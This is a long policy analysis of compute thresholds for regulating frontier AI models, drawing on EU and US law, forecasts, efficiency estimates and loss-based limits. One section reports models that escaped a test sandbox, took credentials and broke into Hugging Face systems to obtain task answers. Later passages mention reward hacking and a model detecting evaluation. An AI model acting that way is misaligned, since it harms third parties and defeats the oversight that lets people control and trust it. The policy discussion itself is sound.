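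A capability trigger requires somebody to test every model, including those that turn out not to need it. Heim and Koessler avoid this by keeping compute as the first filter and testing only the models it catches. They suggest also considering the number of users after release, because a flaw in a widely used model does more damage.

### Who may change the number

The threshold will need changing, which takes political as well as technical judgement. Heim and Koessler show that people can reasonably disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. There is reason to raise it if examinations show that models just above it pose little risk, if cheap compute brings more and more small firms into scope, or if defences against misuse get stronger.

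In Europe, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can raise or lower the threshold. In California, only the legislature can change it. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but it can only recommend changes. The department accepted public comments until 1 June 2026.

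An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, more than two years after Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53. California's expert report, as quoted by the law firm BCLP, asked in March 2025 for thresholds that are "flexible and readily updated". An agency could change the threshold faster than the legislature, perhaps within a month, but it could also raise it that quickly when companies complain. The legislature could limit this risk by letting the agency act alone within a fixed range, say between 10^25 and 10^26, and keeping larger changes for itself.

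### The European and American rules

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across society, but the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or reach. California makes no such exceptions in either direction and defines a frontier model as any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

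New York's original bill combined a compute threshold of 10^26 operations with a training-cost threshold of about $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that replaced the cost threshold with a revenue threshold like California's. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, counts New York and Illinois among the states that have followed California's framework.

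| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Company test | None | Revenue above $500 million for most duties | Revenue above $500 million |
| Main duties | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework, report incidents |
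| Who can change the number | The Commission | The legislature, with yearly advice | The legislature |

The European rule sets a lower threshold than the American laws and demands more of the models it covers. The American laws mostly require disclosure, so a model below their threshold avoids less regulation than one below the European threshold. China may also adopt a compute test. An early draft of a Chinese AI law, which Heim and Koessler cite, lists training compute among the criteria for "critical AI".

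### How many models each threshold would catch

Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast the number of released models above each threshold in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They expected the total compute used for AI worldwide to grow about 4.1-fold a year, and assumed that developers would use 40% of it to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training compute between large and small models in the proportions found in Epoch AI's data for 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90% of training compute went to models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest.

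| Threshold | Models above it, April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

In April 2025, the lower threshold covered about fifteen times as many models as the higher one. Under the median forecast, it would cover only twice as many by the end of 2028. The extra work created by a lower threshold therefore shrinks, in relative terms, as models across the field are trained with more compute.

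A regulator could have to deal with fewer or more models than these totals. European law does not apply to a model that its developer offers only in China, and it may not cover image and video generators. But the law could also apply to companies that modify someone else's model, and Epoch AI's data leave out many less prominent models.

Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that moves with the frontier and covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, a much easier workload to plan for. But this threshold rises whenever somebody trains a bigger model, so a model that was dangerous enough to examine last year may fall out of scope without becoming any safer. Based on Our World in Data's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, the threshold would now be 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP, barely below California's. Developers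 also keep their compute totals secret, so a company could not tell where the threshold was unless a regulator collected the figures and published the result.

### Frontier models below 10^26

The forecast tracks training compute, not capability, so it shows how many models a threshold catches but not whether they are the ones that matter. Evidence from Anthropic gives reason to doubt that they are. On 4 December 2026, its chief science officer reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations. Many used "considerably less", Kaplan wrote, and outside estimates of their compute had typically been too high.

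According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining. California's broader counting rule would therefore not have put these models above the threshold. SB 53 requires a transparency report only for a new or substantially modified frontier model, so the law did not require one for any of them.

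The disclosure also weakens the forecast for 10^26. Kumar and Manning worked from outside estimates of training compute, and if those are too high for other developers as well, fewer models than they expected will cross the threshold. A regulator who saw only a handful of reports might conclude that few powerful models existed.

However, Anthropic gave no totals for individual models, and the "most" in its statement allows for the strongest ones having used more. Vladimir Nesov, commenting in the same LessWrong thread, thinks that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, probably did. For illustration, he supposes that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods have since cut the requirement to a third, in which case a new model of the same strength would still need 10^26 FLOP. His figures are guesses, but they show how a threshold of 10^26 FLOP could still cover the most capable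 models while missing many that are slightly less capable.

Anthropic did not publish its accounting method either, so readers cannot tell whether the totals include the compute used to generate synthetic data, or whether the total for a model that learned from a larger one includes any of the larger model's compute. Nesov suspects that one recent Claude model learned partly from Mythos. If so, a total that leaves out Mythos's compute would understate what it took to produce that model. The figures are also weak evidence about OpenAI or Google, because no outsider has audited them and Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals.

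Even with these gaps, relying on 10^26 alone would be unwise. Anthropic had little to gain by understating its compute, since the statement strengthens the case for regulating more of its own models. McCandlish says that publishing the information is a competitive disadvantage. He concludes that regulators should look at what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of single training runs. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The disclosure is therefore a much stronger argument against thresholds on single runs than against overseeing a company's total compute.

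### The Hugging Face incident and California's review

McCandlish illustrates the weakness of the 10^26 threshold with an incident from July 2026. OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, on cybersecurity tasks, with their usual safety restrictions reduced or switched off. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) describes how the models escaped their isolated test environment through an unknown flaw in the software that connected it to the internet. They inferred that the answers to the tasks might be on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. They then obtained credentials, took over outside computers and broke into part of the platform's live systems.

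Between 9 and 13 July the models carried out 17,600 hacking actions. About 700 agents, each a running copy of a model, joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site that cites an investigation by METR. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its models were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

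California law did not require OpenAI to report any of this. Jonathan Snow, a state emergency official, told legislators in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. McCandlish argues that the incident fell outside the rules because they relied only on a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs, according to a Chinese news report of his post, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

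The Assembly's summary of the law suggests that the incident was unreportable because of the law's test of harm rather than its compute threshold. Developers must report incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and a break-in to steal test answers falls far short of that. Under the same test, a compute threshold of 10^25, or no threshold at all, would not have made the incident reportable. The case is good evidence for a wider duty to report incidents, but it offers little evidence about where to set the compute threshold.

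California's later proposals fit this reading. In November 2026 the state published a review of its AI safety laws, prepared with four outside experts. According to the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the recommendations include wider incident reporting, baseline standards set by the state, and independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. OpenAI has also asked California to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Separately, the state could propose a new compute figure through the Department of Technology's first yearly review of the definitions, due by 1 January 2027.

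### The dispute over 10^25

McCandlish says Anthropic supported the threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 53 as a starting point. Since June 2026, it has proposed 10^25 for the models of large developers. He expects the lower threshold to cover more Claude models and to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. This is some evidence of good faith, but the rule could still be unfair to smaller companies, because a rich company can absorb the cost of compliance more easily.

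David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, raised that objection in October 2026 to a draft federal bill that used the same number and that he said Anthropic had written. In a post that 24/7 Wall St. reproduces in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that as drafted it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

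A threshold of 10^25 on its own does have this problem. At early 2024 prices, renting the compute for a 10^26 run cost at least $100 million, so a 10^25 run cost at least $10 million. A well-funded start-up can afford that, and the price keeps falling. Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 165 models by the end of 2028 also supports the word "eventually".

A revenue test would remove most of the burden on small companies. If the heavier duties applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, as in California, a start-up could cross 10^25 FLOP and still avoid them. The burden also depends on what the law requires above the threshold. Notifying a regulator takes little work, whereas waiting for an outside tester's approval could delay a small company's only product. A legislature could require notice from every developer above 10^25 FLOP, and outside testing only from large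 developers or from anyone above a higher compute threshold.

This compromise exempts a small company with a dangerous model from the examination. In 2024 that seemed a minor risk, since only rich companies could train such a model, but the risk grows as training becomes more efficient. The same trend limits how long a threshold of 10^25 would help, because many of Anthropic's 2026 models were already well below 10^26, and McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI systems take over more of the research on algorithms.

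## Keeping a threshold useful as algorithms improve

Cutting a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP buys a limited amount of time. Suppose that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor *g* each year. If the capability takes *C* FLOP today, then

compute needed after *t* years = *C* / *g*^*t*

and the time until the requirement has fallen by a factor *k* is

*t* = ln *k* / ln *g*

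The table applies this to a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today. It converts compute into chips as before, with H100s that run for 90 days at 40% utilisation.

| *g* | Compute needed after one year | After two years | H100s needed after two years | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 | 2.1 years |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 890 | 1.3 years |
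| 16 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 125 | 10 months |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 9 | 7 months |

After two years, a developer still needs a sizeable cluster if *g* is 3, but only nine chips, little more than one standard server, if *g* is 60. The formula treats *g* as constant and assumes that a developer knows the best current methods, so it gives the earliest date at which a well-informed outsider could match a capability, and most outsiders would take longer.

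### Where the estimates come from

The figure of 3 comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who used more than 200 evaluations of how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard collections of text. They separated the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute and data, and found that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, which is slightly less than a threefold reduction each year. Their data cover only pretraining and end before reasoning models appeared.

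Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured finished models instead. Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models score near 100%, which makes models from different years hard to compare. They therefore placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 scores and the equation

expected score = σ(*a* × (model's capability − benchmark's difficulty))

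Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and *a* describes how widely the tasks within a benchmark vary in difficulty. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The scale uses no information about dates or compute, so the trend it is meant to measure is not built into it. It yields an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

The figures of 16 and 60 come from an informal December 2025 analysis. For each of a series of capability levels, it identified the models that had reached the level with less compute than any before them, then fitted a line to estimate how fast the minimum fell. The median decline was 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to the better-documented levels was 57-fold, which the analysis rounded to 60.

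A critic objected that the result depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had made up for weak methods with huge amounts of compute, making any other model look efficient by comparison. The critic withdrew the objection because, without those models, the median stayed at 16-fold a year and the average fell only to 44-fold. A remaining objection is that the results for individual levels ranged from about twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, which is too scattered to support a precise figure. Newer models may also owe some of their scores to training aimed at benchmarks, or to extra computation when they answer. Even so, the critic thought threefold a year was too low, and forecast that the compute needed to match a DeepSeek model trained with 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP would fall about 13-fold in one year. The analysis's final estimate was 20-fold a year, with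 an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that someone has already achieved. Frontier progress is the extra capability that the largest developers gain from better methods. Catch-up can be faster because followers know the result is possible, can copy published methods and can train on the leader's outputs. To keep covering a particular danger, a threshold would have to fall at the catch-up rate.

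The rate also depends on the size of the training run. Patel and Han (2026, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*) trained small models with each combination of the public methods and public data collections of 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or only 1.9-fold a year. These runs were ten million times smaller than a 10^26 FLOP run, so they are weak evidence about the frontier. They still suggest that much of the improvement comes from choosing and cleaning text, which rules about chips can't easily restrict.

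For a threshold near 10^25, it seems reasonable to plan for the compute requirement to fall by a factor of 6 to 16 a year, or tenfold every 10 to 15 months. The older figure of 3 is better treated as a cautious minimum because it predates a clear acceleration in AI progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before.

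### Access, performance and warning time

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more actors can afford any given capability. The performance effect is that every actor gets more capability for the same money, so those who spend the most still reach new capabilities first.

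A simple example shows both effects. In early 2024, renting the compute for a 10^26 FLOP run cost at least $100 million. Suppose *g* is 6 and each dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing power every year, a rate that *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) takes from Epoch AI. The cost of the same capability then falls 7.8-fold a year, to about $13 million after one year and $1.6 million after two. Meanwhile, a company that keeps spending $100 million gets the equivalent of 7.8 times as much training each year as the year before. After two years, a small firm can afford the capability the leader started with, but the leader's newer models are more capable.

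This gives officials a period of warning. They can test a new capability at a few large companies, then prepare hospitals, banks and software firms before many others have it. If a capability first appears in a model trained with *F* FLOP and the threshold is *L*, then

warning time = ln(*F* / *L*) / ln *g*

GPT-6 Astra's training compute is estimated at 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. With a threshold of 10^26, a developer could train an equally capable model without crossing it after 15 months if *g* is 6, or after 10 months if *g* is 16. With a threshold of 10^25, this warning period would be about 2.5 years or 20 months, respectively. For a capability that first appears at 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the higher threshold would provide less than five months' warning even if *g* is only 6, and it would provide no warning for a capability that first appears below it.

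That last case is already real for the 10^26 FLOP threshold, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less, and it may become normal. Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any one run, even with no limit on its internal research, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of his post. backslashN points out a consequence for international agreements such as the proposed Plan A, which assumed that developers could safely publish better algorithms because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If much smaller clusters are enough, publication shortens the warning time for everybody.

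Officials lose more of the warning time if they wait until a model's release to test it. In November 2026, an internal Anthropic model scored 186.3 on the company's own version of Epoch AI's capability index, while Anthropic's best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. Testing only at release would have detected the internal model's capabilities late. The formula also covers only actors who train a model themselves, and the warning time can end within a day if a model's weights are stolen or published.

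### Does a limit on compute also slow algorithms?

Researchers need chips to find and check better methods, so a limit on compute might also lower *g*. How much it would lower *g* depends on whether the important methods work only at large scale.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that chip restrictions slow algorithmic progress by making it harder to discover and check methods that pay off only at large scale, although smaller improvements continue. His team added well-known improvements to a small version of GPT-2, with 165 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and measured how much extra compute the model would have needed to do as well without them. Three improvements that help at any size gave a combined gain of about 3.5-fold. Methods that pay off only at large scale, above all the transformer, have given gains of 10-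 to 50-fold or more.

Gundlach and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Small-scale tests of individual innovations and published estimates for others explained less than 100-fold. Most of the gain they could explain came from replacing LSTMs, an older network design, with transformers, whose advantage grows with the size of the run.

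A developer confined to small runs would therefore benefit less from many new methods. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a method improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10^20 FLOP and fourfold in a run of 10^25. He is asking whether AI could rapidly improve its own software without more hardware. He thinks scale-dependence is only a small obstacle to this, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, at close to their current scale.

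Barnett, however, concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, then estimated from the original papers how much compute the researchers had used to develop each one. About half could have been developed with no more total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. About half could also have been developed with no more than eight H100s. Nine needed almost no calculation because they rearranged the same mathematics to run faster, although testing some of these took many chips at once.

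The transformer's history partly reconciles these findings. Barnett estimates that its inventors used 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 could perform in about 28 hours at 40% utilisation. They discovered the most valuable scale-dependent method with very little compute, but researchers needed much larger runs to see how valuable it was. A strict cap might leave researchers with many promising ideas and no way to tell which work at scale. Barnett counts innovations without weighting them by their effect, so the "half" in his count could account for far more or far less than half of the progress.

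His data also leave out failed experiments and later tests at scale, which understates the compute that innovation took. But researchers under a cap would try to use less compute, so more innovations would fit under it. He also covered only pretraining and only models with published methods, which excludes most of what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do. Among innovations that took a significant amount of compute, the total per innovation rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s, so a cap at that level might slow progress, though it would not have done so in 2020.

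Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the link directly. Their measure of capability is METR's time horizon, the length of software task (by how long it takes a skilled person) that an AI agent completes half the time. They call it *Y*. Training compute is *C*, compute for experiments is *E*, and *A* is a multiplier for better algorithms:

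*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

rate of change of *A* ∝ *A*^(1 − *β*) × *E*^*λ*

The first equation makes capability depend on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. In the second, experiments produce better algorithms, *λ* sets how much extra experiments help, and *β* allows ideas to become harder to find. From 2019 to 2025 both time horizons and research compute grew at roughly constant rates. Given that, the equations imply

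growth rate of *Y* = constant × growth rate of (*E* + *C*)

If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of time horizons. Whitfill and his co-authors applied this to OpenAI's projections, in which the growth of its compute slows towards 2030. Compared with a simple extension of the trend, AI agents that succeed at month-long tasks 50% of the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and agents that succeed 80% of the time would arrive seven years later.

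In the model, if a rule froze the amount of compute used for research, algorithms would keep improving, but by a smaller percentage each year, so *g* would gradually fall towards 1. This would be the best outcome for a compute threshold, and it requires a limit on all experiments. If the rule limited only single training runs, a company could use the rest of its chips to find ways around the limit.

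The forecast depends on the assumption that experiments, not researchers, are the bottleneck. Whitfill and colleagues say that this rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems do so much research that progress takes off without more chips. They tested a different part of the model, the link between training compute and time horizon. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms stay the same and only the compute changes, the results were close to the predicted straight line on logarithmic axes, but this covers only two families, and the line flattened somewhat at the top. The model's starting assumption of constant growth is also in doubt, because Epoch AI finds that time horizons began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. Progress in pretraining then sped up sharply in 2026, although the world's supply of new computing power was growing more slowly than in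 2023. This does not refute the model, because a single company's research compute can grow faster than the world's, but it makes a forecast based on compute alone look too reassuring.

### Capability that the training total misses

Even a perfect estimate of *g* would not account for the ways a developer can make a model more capable without adding to its training compute. The developer can let the model generate more intermediate reasoning before it answers, or have many copies attempt the same problem. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* notes that capabilities began improving faster over the same few months in which developers increased inference compute, used reinforcement learning more heavily and introduced reasoning models. On one test, which allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, Epoch AI found no acceleration. A regulator who tests a model under such tight conditions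 could badly underestimate its capabilities.

Inference at least costs money each time. An actor with a few dozen chips might solve one hard problem with a model below the threshold, but could not run a million copies. Total compute therefore still limits how widely someone can use a capability. This limit offers little protection against dangers that need only one success, such as finding a serious flaw in a bank's software.

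Reinforcement learning poses a different problem, because a rule can count the compute but the gain per FLOP may be much larger than in pretraining. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that, on OpenAI's published figures, its base models hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of the progress came from later training and the move to reasoning models. An agency could respond by setting a separate, lower threshold for reinforcement learning compute, to cover models whose capabilities change a lot even though their total compute is modest.

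Distillation lets a small developer benefit from a training run it never paid for, and probably explains some of the highest estimates of *g*. If small models improve quickly because they are trained on the output of large ones, a limit on the largest models would slow the small ones too, and *g* would fall. But the limit would not prevent distillation from models that already exist. Anyone with enough paid access to a strong model can collect its answers, so a government worried about distillation has to look at who is buying unusual volumes of output as well as who is training models.

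Developers can also split one training run between sites. Ordinary training requires very fast connections because the chips exchange results after every step. With DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the copies are combined. An early demonstration was INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained in 2024 on machines across three continents. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token puts its training on a trillion tokens (pieces of text) at about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, far below any legal threshold.

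If the law adds up a developer's compute across every site, company and cloud account, splitting a training run doesn't change the duty to report it, but it does make the duty harder to enforce. A 10^25 FLOP run on 3,200 H100s could be split across ten sites with 320 chips each. Each site would draw only about 450 kilowatts, which makes it harder to find, and a rule that applies only to clusters larger than this would miss all ten.

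### Lowering the threshold on a schedule

The obvious remedy is to divide the threshold by *g* each year. Suppose a law starts at 10^26 FLOP in January 2027 and assumes that *g* is 6. The threshold falls to 1.7 × 10^25 in 2028, 2.8 × 10^24 in 2029 and 4.6 × 10^23 in 2030. A training run at the 2030 threshold takes about 150 H100s for 90 days, which would cost roughly half a million dollars at early 2024 prices. By then the law would cover a great many universities and start-ups.

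A schedule can also be badly wrong. If legislators assume that algorithms become 3 times more efficient each year and the true figure is 16, then after two years the threshold is 28 times too high. An annual measurement would be safer. The regulator could ask each large developer for the least compute with which it has matched the capabilities of a fixed set of older models, then use the answers to set the new threshold. Davidson wants companies to publish data on how much their algorithms improve, for different reasons, and the regulator could use the same data. A developer might exaggerate the compute it needs, so an auditor should be able to see the records.

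The law should also set a floor for the reductions, perhaps 10^24 FLOP. Below it, a government would do better to assume that the capability is widely available and put its effort into defences. Just above it, a short notification could be enough.

A ceiling meant to pace AI development still lets capability rise if it stays at a fixed number of FLOP, because better algorithms make the same compute *g* times as effective each year. To let this "effective compute" grow by a factor of *h* each year, a government must multiply the ceiling by *h*/*g* annually. If *g* is 6, it could cut the ceiling to a third of its previous level each year and effective compute would still double.

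### Testing capability directly

A capability test does not go out of date in this way, because a model that can break into a hospital's network is equally dangerous whether training it took 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP. The single scale that Ho, Denain and their colleagues built could even serve as a general trigger, with duties that begin at a chosen score.

But a single number would hide specialised skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that involved images. A model could sit below a general limit and still be unusually good at finding software flaws. The scale is also least certain for the hardest new benchmarks, which matter most at the frontier, because few models have done well on them yet. General scores are more useful for spotting that a model has jumped ahead than for deciding on safeguards.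 That decision requires tests of the particular danger, in which the model has good tools and plenty of inference compute.

By the time such tests happen, the developer may have used the model internally for weeks or had its weights stolen. Compute remains useful as a first filter, and a regulator can supplement it with other signs, such as a sudden rise in the general score or heavy use of a new model in the developer's own research.

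### Pretraining loss as a common limit

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that comes earlier than capability tests and takes account of better algorithms. Loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave probability *p* to each piece of text that actually came next, then

loss = average of −ln *p*

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely options. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from training models to predict. He wants developers to compare perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. Each company would adopt "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached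 an agreed milestone.

If researchers find a way to train an equally good base model with a tenth of the compute, a FLOP threshold may miss it, but a limit on loss still applies. Unlike a benchmark, loss has no maximum score for models to reach, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A limit would therefore stay useful for less time. OpenAI's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732, against 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. That difference would have taken 16 months at the old rate but takes just over two months at the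 new one, so an annual review of the limit would be far too slow.

The acceleration may be partly a measurement artefact, since the sample of code was small and GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4. But Anthropic's curve, measured on different data, also steepens in 2026. Capability scores did not accelerate nearly as much, so nobody can yet say how much more dangerous a model becomes when its loss falls by a given amount.

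Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that loss cannot measure gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's models illustrate this well. The capability scores below come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
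| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the much more capable o3. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

Kaplan's next objection is that developers could make loss look worse by changing how training winds down, or by training towards a somewhat different objective, while losing little of the final model's ability. Customers do not pay for low loss, but a company that wanted to look weak on capability tests would have to sell a worse product or lie. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example that a model trained never to produce the letter Z would have infinite perplexity and could still be extremely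 capable. They think competent auditors would catch anything so crude, but would struggle with honest changes of method, such as training a model to predict several pieces of text at once.

The most serious objection is that a limit on pretraining could make AI more dangerous, because companies would put their effort into very heavy reinforcement learning on smaller base models. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a mistake in how one of them assigns rewards can teach a model to chase the score instead of doing the task. Kaplan argues that better base models are easier to align, citing an automated audit of four models that went through later training together. The misalignment score fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the strongest, Fable 5.2.

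Four models from one company are weak evidence for this, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested, which may be the only reason it behaved better. Models with lower loss can also do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they watch. The objection is a good reason to limit reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, but a weaker reason to leave pretraining unlimited.

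Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on loss, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. Each company now measures loss on its own data, but they think a neutral body could easily build a shared test set. They worry most about an overhang of unused algorithms, which a rival could also steal, so they would like to restrict research on pretraining methods as well. They also suspect that existing base models could already be trained to outperform human AI researchers without more pretraining. If so, a limit on loss would come too late to hold back progress by itself.

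Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores taken after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) likewise gives the share of development work done by AI at least as much weight as the usual performance measures. Under Kaplan's plan, independent evaluators inside the companies would test unreleased models, and a company would wait some days before using a new model for research.

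This combination is the most promising remedy, because a developer would find it hard to distort every measure at once. But it depends heavily on the developers, who run the training, hold the test results and decide what evaluators may see. Compute is a cruder measure, but a cloud company can report it independently, and an auditor can use that report to check whether a developer has disclosed all of its large training runs.

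## Requiring developers to report their compute

An auditor can check a developer's training runs against a cloud company's records only if someone has a duty to report them. Governments have so far asked for reports on individual training runs and large clusters. Newer proposals would require each company to account for all the computation done on its chips.

### The 2023 executive order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect two kinds of report. Companies training or planning to train a model above the order's thresholds had to describe the project and its security, say who held the weights, and report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

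The cluster reporting rule covered any cluster in one data centre that was connected at more than 100 gigabits per second and could perform 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that speed takes 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 50,000 in 8-bit. A cluster of 32,000 H100s could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days but would have been too small to report, so officials would have known of the run only if the developer told them.

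The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president survey companies to judge whether industry can meet the needs of national defence. Using it meant the White House did not need a vote in Congress, but critics argued that Congress had written the Act to deal with shortages of military goods, not to supervise software. The survey power lets officials demand answers, which they must keep confidential if the company asks, but it does not let them stop a training run. Someone who wilfully refuses to answer risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

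The Commerce Department ran a pilot survey in 2024, and in September its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule. Companies would report every quarter whether they had started a training run above 10^26 operations or acquired a computing cluster above 10^20 operations per second, or planned to do either within six months. The bureau would then send questions about testing and security, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The bureau expected the rule to affect at most 15 companies, so a small office could have read every report.

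President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had issued a final rule. This ended Commerce's instruction to collect the reports and removed the policy basis for the proposed rule. It left the Defense Production Act in place, so a later president could quickly send out a similar survey, provided that Congress keeps renewing the Act. But companies have little reason to build a reporting system for a duty that may end after the next election, and a statute would give them more reason to do so.

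### What Europe and California ask for now

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission expects developers to estimate the total before the main training run starts, and accepts any method accurate to within 30%. A model reported at 8 × 10^24 FLOP might therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold.

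A developer can make the estimate from the number of chips and the time they ran, or from the design of the model:

pretraining compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

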